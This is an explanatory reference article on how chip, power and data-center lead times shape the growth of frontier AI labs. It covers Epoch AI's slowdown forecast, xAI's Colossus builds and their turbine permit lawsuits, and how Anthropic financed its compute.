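# Whether data center, power and chip lead times limit how fast a leading AI company can expand

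## How AI hardware is built, and what a lead time limits

The most capable AI models run on specialized chips. The companies that develop these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are often called frontier labs. They need very large numbers of chips, first to train a model and then to run it for users, which is called inference. "Compute" means the total computing capacity of the AI chips that are installed and running. New compute depends on chip factories, data centers, power plants and grid connections, which take roughly one to five years to add. The time between deciding to obtain something and the day it works is its lead time.

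Lead times bear on whether a company or state that makes an AI breakthrough could gain a sudden lead, meaning an advantage that grows large within months, before rivals can respond. If hardware were available on demand, it could get ahead by buying more. If hardware takes years to build, a sudden lead would seem to require either better software or a different use of chips that are already running. Whether this reasoning holds depends first on how the hardware is built.

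### From wafer to running cluster

An AI chip begins as a logic wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory (a "fab") prints the processors. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced wafers for AI, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the resources behind AI. Three other companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that feed data to the processor. Wafers and memory can be made in parallel, but both must be ready before advanced packaging, in which TSMC mounts processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC calls this process CoWoS. Epoch AI assumes that the finished wafer leaves the fab about ten weeks before the chip ships, and that the chip enters packaging about eight weeks before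 it ships.

Those lead times apply to customers who already have a place on an existing production line. Adding a line takes longer because TSMC has to build the cleanroom before it can install machines in it. Epoch AI estimates that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years.

Finished chips go into servers, which go into racks. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 processors and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which large chillers cool. The electricity comes from the grid, on-site generators, or both. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was to start on its own gas turbines and add a grid connection later. Backup generators, usually diesel,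 cover outages. The new compute is available only after network cables join the racks into a cluster.

Much of this can happen at once. A builder can pour concrete, order turbines and apply for a grid connection while the chips are still wafers. What cannot happen early is the last step, since a rack needs a building, cooling and power before anyone can switch it on. In rough terms:

time to a running cluster ≈ the longest of (chips, building, cooling, power) + installation

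The branches run in parallel, so the slowest one sets the opening date, and speeding up any other does not bring it forward. If chips take nine months and power takes thirty, a buyer who gets the chips in five only has to store them for longer. Large sites are less constrained by this because they open in stages. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site would run its first phase in March 2026 and the whole site by September 2027.

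### Measuring compute

Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. One H100e is the peak calculation speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100e, a figure that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates to January 2026. The unit is a little crude, because two clusters with the same H100e count can do quite different amounts of work depending on their memory and the links between their chips. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year in which compute grew 2.6-fold.

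The other common measure is electrical power, in gigawatts (GW), but how many chips a gigawatt can run depends on what the figure includes. Epoch AI estimates that servers need 1.53 times the power of the processors inside them, that all the computing equipment needs 1.14 times the power of the servers, and that the whole facility at its peak needs 1.4 times the power of the computing equipment. Multiplied together, these come to 2.44, so a one-gigawatt facility has about 0.41 GW for its processors, enough for some 400,000 chips at around 1,000 watts each.

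Epoch AI estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Per gigawatt of total facility power, the figure is closer to $30 billion because fewer servers fit within the same power limit. Other estimates vary widely. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports about $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Part of the cost recurs every few years as chips wear out or become outdated. For a site with one gigawatt of computing equipment, Epoch AI's model estimates a cost of about $8.5 billion a year, rising to $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years.

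The slowest branch has changed from year to year. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that packaging held back chip production in 2023, power for data centers was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, and wafers and memory became the tightest constraint in 2026. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis agree about 2026, describing packaging as easing and placing the main shortage in the fabs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) instead dates the packaging shortage to late 2024 and early 2025, with memory tightening afterward. Most of the disagreement arises because Epoch AI compared only the parts of a chip and left out power. Packaging could well have been the scarcest part of a chip in a year when builders were mostly waiting for electricity.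 The main constraint also differs between companies. Microsoft still named energy as its main worry in late 2025, a few months before OpenAI executives said that their own limit had moved from power to chips.

### Growth rate and response time

A lead time limits how fast a buyer can respond to something unexpected, but it does not by itself limit growth that the buyer planned in advance. Long lead times therefore do not mean that AI companies can only grow slowly.

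A hypothetical company must order its hardware three years ahead. It ends 2026 with 100,000 H100e running, and its orders arrive on schedule.

| Year of order | Year of delivery | H100e delivered | Total at end of delivery year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2027 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| 2025 | 2028 | 1,200,000 | 1,600,000 |
| 2026 | 2029 | 4,800,000 | 6,400,000 |

The company quadruples its compute every year, which is about 12 percent growth a month, and its hardware has a three-year lead time. Suppose that in the last week of December 2026 its researchers make a breakthrough, and ten times the hardware would be worth almost any price. January's delivery will still be about 12,000 H100e, because the company settled that number in 2024, and hardware ordered in January 2027 will arrive in 2030. By the end of June the company will have doubled its compute, as it would have without the breakthrough,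 and a rival on the same schedule will have doubled its compute too.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. Buyers manage to grow this fast by paying early. In the 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel says that a big part of Google's $180 billion of capital spending goes to deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, and another part to data center construction for 2027.

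In the table, however, the company has 6.3 million H100e on order at the end of 2026, 63 times what it has running. With a one-year lead time and the same growth, it would have only three times its running stock on order. A long lead time therefore makes planned growth harder to finance and riskier, because the buyer must commit enormous sums before it knows whether customers will want the product. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, AI policy researcher Lennart Heim says that software companies used to scale ten or a hundred times on short notice, whereas an AI company wants to build exactly what it will need but cannot forecast it.

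According to Patel, Anthropic deliberately signed for less compute than it could have because it feared bankruptcy, and then its revenue grew much faster than it had forecast. It had to turn to providers it would earlier have avoided, in a market where some labs were paying up to $2.40 an hour for H100s that cost about $1.40 an hour to run. Patel still expected it to end 2026 with five or six gigawatts, far above its original plan. A late buyer can therefore get hardware by outbidding someone else, but the bid doesn't increase the supply of chips.

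### Where a sudden lead could come from

It helps to separate the ways in which a company can come to have more computing work done. The following identity is this reference's own bookkeeping and not a published model:

usable capacity for a task = world compute × the company's share × the fraction assigned to the task × output per chip

With 15 million H100e in the world, a company that holds a tenth of them has 1.5 million. If it assigns 40 percent to research, that is 600,000 H100e. Output per chip (strictly, per H100e) is the amount of useful work each of those does. Better software, such as an improved algorithm or a more capable model, raises output per chip without any change to the chips.

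A lead is a comparison, so the useful step is to divide one company's capacity by a rival's:

capacity of A ÷ capacity of B = (share of A ÷ share of B) × (fraction of A ÷ fraction of B) × (output per chip of A ÷ output per chip of B)

World compute cancels out when two companies are compared, so if TSMC doubled its production tomorrow and everyone kept the same share, nobody would gain a lead. That leaves the ratios between the companies' shares, assignment and output per chip. For a company to go from level with its rival to ten times ahead, at least one of these three ratios must rise by a factor of 2.15 or more, since 2.15 cubed is about ten. Equal increases by both companies also cancel out, so a sudden lead requires a jump in share, assignment or output per chip that the rival doesn't match.

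A company's share of the world's chips and the fraction of its own chips it gives to a task can never exceed one, which limits how much either can grow. Heim cites reports that these companies used roughly 60 percent of their compute for research and development. A company in that position could increase its research compute by a factor of at most 1.67, even if it gave research everything. A narrower task that starts with two percent of the chips could gain far more. Companies' shares have changed slowly when they grew through ordinary purchases. If OpenAI grew fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, its share rose by about a third that year. Output per chip has no such mathematical limit, which is reason enough to watch software most closely.

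The argument under test can now be put as premises and a conclusion.

1. A sudden lead requires one company's usable capacity for some important task to rise far above its rivals' within months.
2. That can happen only through a jump in share, in the fraction assigned to the task or in output per chip, which rivals do not match.
3. No company can add much new hardware within months beyond what it has already ordered, because fabs, power plants, grid connections and buildings take one to five years.
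4. No company can take much existing or promised hardware from others within months, because their owners and customers hold on to it.
5. Therefore a sudden lead must come from better software or from using existing chips differently.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The premise about taking hardware from others seems the weakest, since a lease or a takeover requires no new fab, and a state may have means that a company lacks. Even if the conclusion is true, it only limits where a sudden lead could come from and doesn't rule one out.

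There are three main views on whether lead times limit how fast a leading AI company can expand. The first is that they hold every AI company back. Epoch AI makes this case most clearly in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, where its best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting. The second is that money and urgency shorten lead times. Its proponents most often cite Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in 122 days when one to two years was typical. The third is that AI research removes the need to wait, because AI systems improve AI software, the better software speeds up the next improvement, and progress accelerates on the same hardware. Forethought defends that possibility in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) against the objection that experiments would run short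 of chips.

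## The view that lead times hold every AI company back

Epoch AI set out this view in a September 2025 post by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho. They expect compute at the leading labs to grow more slowly, for two connected reasons. Nobody knows how much money a much larger stock of chips will earn, so investors will fund the expansion in steps and check the results of each one before funding the next. Bigger steps also take longer to build, so the wait for results grows with each step.

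The argument depends on both reasons together. Long lead times slow a company whose investors want to see the last purchase pay off before funding the next, but not one that orders years ahead regardless of results.

### How lead times grow with scale

Edelman and Ho match each level of investment with the thing that takes longest to obtain at that level.

| Main constraint | One lab's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
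|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

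Several of these estimates rest on one or two projects. Meta waited six months for 10,000 extra chips for a research cluster. The developer Crusoe planned to bring its Abilene campus to 1.2 GW two years after construction began, while Meta's Hyperion site, at over 1.5 GW, was expected to take four or five years. Edelman and Ho's estimate is closer to Abilene's two years because large sites open building by building. For a factory upgrade, they add time for installation and tuning to the 12 to 18 months that ASML's machines take to arrive. They think a new factory becomes necessary when one lab wants tens of millions of chips or more. By comparison, TSMC made one to two million H100s in 2024.

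The rule of roughly one extra year per tenfold increase comes from comparing $30 million with $300 billion. Over those four tenfold increases, the lead time rises from almost nothing to about four and a half years. The start and end points of the measurement are both imprecise. For a factory, Edelman and Ho measure from when investors can credibly signal that they will pay to somewhere between the first chips and full output.

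The bottom rows of the table are a problem because they are based on one lab's investment, while a chip factory's spare capacity depends on everyone's orders. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the capital spending of the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centers, at nearly $700 billion for 2026. That is more than twice the level at which new factories are needed in the table, though no single lab was near it. So a lab spending $10 billion may already be waiting for factory capacity. This supports the claim that lead times hold *every* company back. If lead times depended only on each lab's own investment, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would face lead times a year shorter and could catch up.

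### From $15 billion to a trillion dollars

The worked forecast starts with OpenAI, which in 2025 had, by Epoch AI's estimate, over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. A trillion dollars' worth is 67 times as much:

years on trend = ln(1,000 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(2.2) ≈ 5.3

Counted from the middle of 2025, that gives a date near the end of 2030, which matches the published "around 2030". When Edelman and Ho account for lead times, they move the date to around 2035.

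Their rule adds one year of lead time for each tenfold increase. A 67-fold increase is 1.82 tenfold increases, so the last purchase takes 1.82 years longer to arrive than the first. Adding that delay once gives 2032. The date reaches 2035 only if delays accumulate, as they would if investors funded the second round only after the first was running. The second round would then start late by the first round's delay and add a longer delay of its own, and the third would start late by both.

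The answer depends heavily on the number of rounds, which the post does not give. If each of *n* rounds multiplies the stock by the same factor and starts only after the previous one has delivered, the total delay is 1.82 × (*n* + 1) ÷ 2 years. The table below is a reconstruction from the published numbers, not Epoch AI's own calculation.

| Rounds of investment | Growth in each round | Total delay | Trillion dollars reached in |
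|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67-fold | 1.8 years | 2032 |
| 2 | 8.2-fold | 2.7 years | 2033 |
| 3 | 4.1-fold | 3.6 years | 2034 |
| 4 | 2.9-fold | 4.6 years | 2035 |
| 5 | 2.3-fold | 5.5 years | 2036 |

The published date is consistent with investors pausing each time the stock has almost tripled. But Edelman and Ho's example of incremental investment uses tenfold increments, which would mean about two rounds and a date in 2033. The forecast therefore depends on both how long things take to build and how often investors pause, and there is much less evidence about the pauses.

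The starting figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* puts OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill at a little over $15 billion, about three times its 2024 spending, so the $15 billion appears to be a year's spending rather than the value of the chips in use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 GW of capacity, which would have cost more than $50 billion to build at around $30 billion per gigawatt. If that is the starting figure, growth of 2.2-fold a year reaches a trillion dollars in 2029. This moves the dates by about a year but doesn't change the argument.

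Edelman and Ho have doubts of their own. A government with enough political will could spend heavily to shorten the schedule, which they call an "AI Manhattan Project". Builders can start on permits before they have funding. Robots might speed up construction and AI systems might improve project designs, though Edelman and Ho call this very speculative. They also mention Colossus, and concede that there is little evidence on how much time extra money saves.

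They still expect a slowdown, but say that each tenfold increase might add only four months "instead of 8 months". The eight-month figure is puzzling, since the rest of the post uses a year. With four rounds of investment, eight months per tenfold increase would put the trillion-dollar date in late 2033, and four months would put it in 2032. At the low end, the delay is a year and a half over seven years, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in spending.

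### Whether investors wait for returns

The premise about investors seems plausible. A thousandfold expansion costs at least a thousand times as much, so a mistake about the returns would be ruinous. Edelman and Ho point out that an economic model called GATE implies that $25 trillion should be invested in AI immediately, a result they call dubious. They also note that investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024.

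OpenAI has since cut its spending plans and then raised them, as investors would expect of a company still working out how much to build. Altman had spoken of $1.4 trillion for 30 GW. By February 2026 the target was about $600 billion through 2030 (Business Standard, 2026, *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO*). A presentation in July raised it to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The $122 billion the company raised in March could run out in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, so it will have to go back to investors before most of the hardware exists.

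Anthropic was cautious early on about signing for compute, as the premise predicts. At a conference in December 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the company's future need for compute a "cone of uncertainty", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. He also complained there that some rivals were "YOLO-ing", according to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

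Later financing fits the premise badly. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how lenders committed nearly $50 billion to hardware and buildings for Anthropic, much of it before the company's revenue rose sharply, with suppliers guaranteeing part of the debt. The lenders release the money for chips in about 16 stages, each following a delivery of equipment that can serve as collateral. They don't check whether the previous stage has earned anything, as they would in the step-by-step investment that Edelman and Ho had in mind.

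Anthropic has since committed $895.4 billion through 2045 to compute and chip deals that it largely cannot cancel, according to The Indian Express, which cites Anthropic's share prospectus. An earlier version of the prospectus listed $518 billion, and Anthropic had to pay about 80 percent of that whether or not it used the capacity, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the five largest deals would cost $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice what Anthropic was earning in mid-2026.

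Investors didn't wait, partly because they had other evidence of returns. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's rose from about $9 billion to more than $47 billion in the first five months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. All of that revenue came from chips that were already running, so investors could track it monthly and decide on the next site without waiting for the last one to open. Edelman and Ho had allowed for something like this when they wrote that better benchmarks might one day show economic value in advance, but here the evidence came from ordinary sales.

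The premise could still hold at larger sums. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its commitments, and notes that growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $16.8 billion after more than doubling the quarter before. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the hyperscalers' combined capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they must draw on savings or outside investors, who can ask to see results before they invest.

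### The forecast against 2026

OpenAI's compute spending would have risen from $15 billion in 2025 to $33 billion in 2026 if it had followed the 2.2-fold annual trend with no slowdown. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI instead committed to about $50 billion, triple the 2025 figure. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

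Edelman and Ho wrote that compute scaling was "likely to slow down soon". Their model, with four rounds of investment, projects growth falling to about 1.8-fold a year in the first round and 1.4-fold in the last. The first round should have been under way in 2026, but spending sped up. Some of the increase came from higher prices, since Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above its usual rates, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Higher prices don't explain nearly enough of the increase to make the near-term forecast right.

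But it doesn't refute the claim about larger scales. Spending of $40 billion or $50 billion a year is still far below the $300 billion row of the table. Much of the hardware that began running in 2026 also came from decisions made one to three years earlier, so it shows how willing people were to invest then. And a lab can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which postpones when it has to wait for new factories.

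A forecast that can always be moved to a larger scale is of little use unless some evidence could count against it. The labs' own plans offer a test. If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 and $856 billion in total from 2026 through 2030, its spending grows about 1.6-fold a year on average after 2026, roughly half the current rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic was on course for more than 3.5 GW in 2026, at least 2.5 times as much, and aimed to double that in 2027.

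Both companies are therefore planning for slower growth, as Edelman and Ho would expect, though a shortage of money would lead to the same plans as a shortage of power plants. If either company is still tripling its spending in 2029, at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, the lead-time view will have proved wrong at the scale where it was meant to apply.

Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times, so even a renter at this scale faces a lead time well above the zero years in the table's first row. A further $125 billion to $150 billion of reserved capacity becomes available only in 2028 to 2031, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

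### Others who expect a slowdown

Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, shares part of this view. According to The Indian Express, he said in September 2026 that compute was the bottleneck for all of the company's progress, and he blamed a shortage of power and labor. Labor adds to the constraints that Edelman and Ho considered, since they admit that they left out the time needed to train enough workers.

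Josh You of Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion without relying on lead times. Once OpenAI and Anthropic use most of the world's compute, they can grow only as fast as the supply does. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. He thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates the whole economy. He doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly, because even constant spending would keep adding chips for years. His argument is stronger than the original because it holds even if investors are endlessly patient.

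Other forecasts concern the compute used to train a single model. Epoch AI finds that training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020 and will reach nine months around 2027, after which extending them further stops making economic sense. Labs would then have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same pace. *Slowdown After 2028* also points to a shortage of text. It estimates that a very large model trained in 2026 could use 400 trillion tokens (word fragments), more than the whole unfiltered Common Crawl archive of the web was thought to contain.

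Predictions like these have a poor record so far. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, once expected growth in computing power to slow, pushing researchers to rely less on adding more of it. Labs instead bought more than ever. According to Epoch AI, the amount of AI computing capacity added worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. But 2023 was the year of the rush that followed ChatGPT, and the signs of further slowing since then are not statistically significant.

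## The view that money and urgency shorten lead times

Edelman and Ho named Colossus as a reason to doubt their own forecast. People who hold the second view go further and argue that quoted lead times apply to ordinary buyers, who join the usual queue and order the usual equipment. They say a buyer with enough money and urgency can replace each slow item with something that already exists, such as an old factory instead of a new building, or rented generators instead of a grid connection.

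xAI did both. According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile based on satellite images and public filings, utilities told Elon Musk's team that power for its first cluster would take years. The company brought in mobile gas generators instead. When xAI began a second and larger site, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, asked whether the first had been a one-time wonder, and their short answer was no.

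The claim is about buildings, cooling and power. It can hold even though nobody has built a leading-edge chip factory in four months, provided the chips a buyer wants are already in production.

### Colossus 1

xAI started with a building. An Electrolux appliance factory in southwest Memphis had stood empty since 2020, according to *The Factory That Changed Everything*. It had 785,000 square feet of space, floors strong enough for server racks and an industrial electricity supply. A holding company bought it for $35 million in December 2023. xAI leased it on March 22, 2024, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, which draws on the share prospectus of SpaceX, xAI's owner since February 2026.

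Power was the harder part. The first 100,000 chips needed about 130 MW, and the local utility couldn't supply that without a new substation. Generators on trailers began arriving in June 2024, and xAI had up to 18 gas turbines on the site that summer. The substation began delivering 150 MW on May 1, 2025, less than a year after xAI asked for the grid connection, which was still quick for one. Measured AI attributes the speed largely to xAI's agreement to cut its demand by 50 to 80 percent whenever the grid came under strain, perhaps four or five times a year. xAI also paid the substation's $35 million cost up front, to recover it through rebates on its bills.

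xAI had first tried to get its chips through Oracle's cloud service, and then bought them itself to save time, according to Epoch AI. The order was large, but it was only 5 to 10 percent of the H100s that TSMC made in 2024, on lines that were already running. Buyers at the time typically waited tens of weeks for H100s. Since 122 days is about 17 weeks, xAI probably either ordered before the count began or got its chips ahead of other customers.

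The 122-day figure comes from Musk. Fortune (2024) quotes his announcement on September 2, 2024 that the cluster had come online that weekend and had taken 122 days "from start to finish", but he didn't explain what counted as the start. Counting back from the announcement gives a start date in early May. Measured AI dates the opening to July, and July 22 is 122 days after the lease began. If the September date is right, xAI had held the lease for more than five months when the cluster came online. Epoch AI warns in its notes on construction timelines that such differences are common, because some companies count from the first power draw and others from the day the cluster runs.

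Epoch AI assumes that a data center normally needs 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. Colossus had a roof from the first day, so by that measure xAI saved about a month. Most of its advantage over the usual one to two years came from construction that Electrolux had paid for long before. This comparison somewhat understates xAI's saving, because the 150-day figure is based on cooling and power equipment being ready on time, and xAI had to bring in both. The clearest saving was in power, since without the generators the chips would have waited for the substation until May 2025, eight months after Musk's announcement.

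### Colossus 2

In February 2025 xAI bought a two-year-old warehouse of about a million square feet, also in Memphis. By August 22 the site had 119 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, according to a count by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. They calculated that xAI had done in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. But installed chillers do not show that chips are running, and according to Measured AI the building came online only in January 2026, ten or eleven months after the purchase.

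The much shorter times that circulate for both sites each measure one stage of the work.

| Stage | Reported time | Already in place |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first 100,000 chips | 122 days | Factory building |
| Colossus 1, next 100,000 chips | 92 days | Working data center |
| Colossus 2, 200 MW of cooling | about 6 months | Warehouse |
| Colossus 2, first 110,000 chips | 91 days | Warehouse and, apparently, most of the cooling |
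| Colossus 2, next 110,000 chips | 64 days | Working data center |

If the 91 days ended when the building opened in January, they began in October or early November, well after the chillers arrived.

To power the warehouse, xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and ran power lines from there. It rented turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which at the time owned about 600 MW of turbines and was renting about 400 MW of them to xAI. By mid-May 2026, Cleanview counted 59 turbines at Southaven, with a capacity of about 1.3 GW. Colossus 2 had no grid power for its computers.

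A data center running without the grid needs batteries as well as generators. Chips that train a model together start and stop their calculations in step, so power demand can swing by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Large Tesla batteries discharge when demand peaks and charge when it dips. In Tesla's own field data, generators became unstable when operators switched the batteries off.

The time saved here seems more certain than at Colossus 1. Nine months is a large margin over three experienced builders, even if it applies only to cooling. By the end of March 2026, 13 months after xAI bought the warehouse, Colossus 2 and a third building next to it had around 700 MW of computing equipment. As at Colossus 1, others had already done part of the work: the warehouse was nearly new, the old power plant still had its transmission lines, and Solaris had ordered turbines before the rush.

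Speed doesn't seem to have made the building itself more expensive. An early draft of SpaceX's prospectus put the cost of the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. SpaceX removed this from the final version. The figure can't include the chips, which Epoch AI estimates cost about ten times as much, and it may also exclude the rented turbines. The urgency is easier to see in the company's overall spending. SpaceX's AI division spent $12.7 billion on capital investments in 2025, on revenue of $3.2 billion, and in April 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy another $2 billion of mobile turbines.

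xAI has not escaped the wait for permanent turbines. Mississippi issued a permit for 41 of them in March 2026, and two months later none were in place. By October the site had 69 temporary turbines, and the state had let some of them run for five months past their 12-month limit because the permanent ones were late, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

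### Permits and pollution

xAI saved some of its time by running turbines before it had air permits for them. At Colossus 1 it relied on an exemption that lasted 364 days, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, counted as many as 35 turbines from the air. It objected that they emitted formaldehyde, which causes cancer, and nitrogen oxides, which form smog, close to predominantly Black neighborhoods where the cancer risk was already four times the national average. xAI answered that its turbines would have emission controls, and pointed to the jobs and taxes it brought. It later removed 20 turbines and got permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

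The dispute in Mississippi is larger. State regulators wrote in July 2025 that turbines on trailers were "mobile" and "temporary" and so needed no permit for up to a year. xAI began installing them the next month, seven months before the state approved the permanent plant. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports that the federal Environmental Protection Agency took the opposite position on mobile turbines in January 2026. In April the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act. It says the turbines could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

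The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case on national security grounds because the US military uses xAI's models. Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19. On October 30 she also rejected xAI's motion and held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. She had not yet decided whether to order them shut down while the case continued.

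ServerNews' *SpaceX не смогла отделаться от иска NAACP по поводу загрязнения воздуха* mentions a possible $6.1 million penalty for building in Mississippi without permits, an amount that would hardly matter to a company of this size. A shutdown order would matter a great deal, since xAI has told the court that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. In August the company said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a permitted plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. xAI got its chips running sooner by accepting the risk of a court-ordered shutdown, and another company could do the same only where regulators are as accommodating as Mississippi's.

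### Methods that other builders use

Any company with enough money can do most of what xAI did. It can take over a site that already has a large power connection, as cloud companies have done with cryptocurrency mines, and skip the years the miner spent getting that connection. Epoch AI points out that such a site is worth far more than an empty field, because it may also come with permits, electrical equipment and a builder who has begun work.

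On-site power usually comes from turbines built around jet engine cores. One supplier, ProEnergy, converts used Boeing 767 engines into 48 MW generators mounted on trailers. Crews can have one running within 30 days of its arrival, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jet engine shortages threaten AI data center expansion*. Crusoe bought 29 similar turbines, enough for nearly a gigawatt, around the time it was building OpenAI's Abilene site.

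Building in phases also lets crews get faster with practice. xAI's second phase took 25 percent less time than the first at Colossus 1 and 30 percent less at Colossus 2. A company can hire several developers to work on different sites at once, so that no single delay holds up everything.

Buyers can also pay for a place in a queue. One developer reportedly paid $25 million just to reserve a future turbine delivery. Paying for a reservation, like outbidding a rival for chips, does not increase the supply.

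### How Anthropic financed five sites at once

Anthropic combined several of these methods for the $50 billion of American data centers it announced in November 2025. Epoch AI traces the two sets of loans behind that plan in its August 2026 study.

Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. A company set up for the deal borrows the money, buys the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits from the sale of TPU systems, can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The proceeds go first to the lenders who provided $30 billion of the debt, and Broadcom covers any shortfall, up to a reported $29 billion. The lenders who provided the other $4.5 billion are repaid last and have no such guarantee. They charge 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75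 percent on most of the $30 billion.

Another $15.2 billion pays for the buildings, with 1.43 GW of capacity for computing equipment.

| Site | Developer | Capacity | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion |
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion |
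| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion |

TeraWulf, Hut 8 and Cipher all began as bitcoin miners. At each site, a separate company borrows money, builds the data center and rents it to Fluidstack, a cloud provider, which supplies it to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the loss and the lenders bear the rest, with the building as collateral. At Lake Mariner, Google's promise to cover losses takes effect only when the lease on a finished building begins. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf to complete the work. They charge 7.75 percent interest there, and the study suggests that this rate partly reflects the risk of construction delays.

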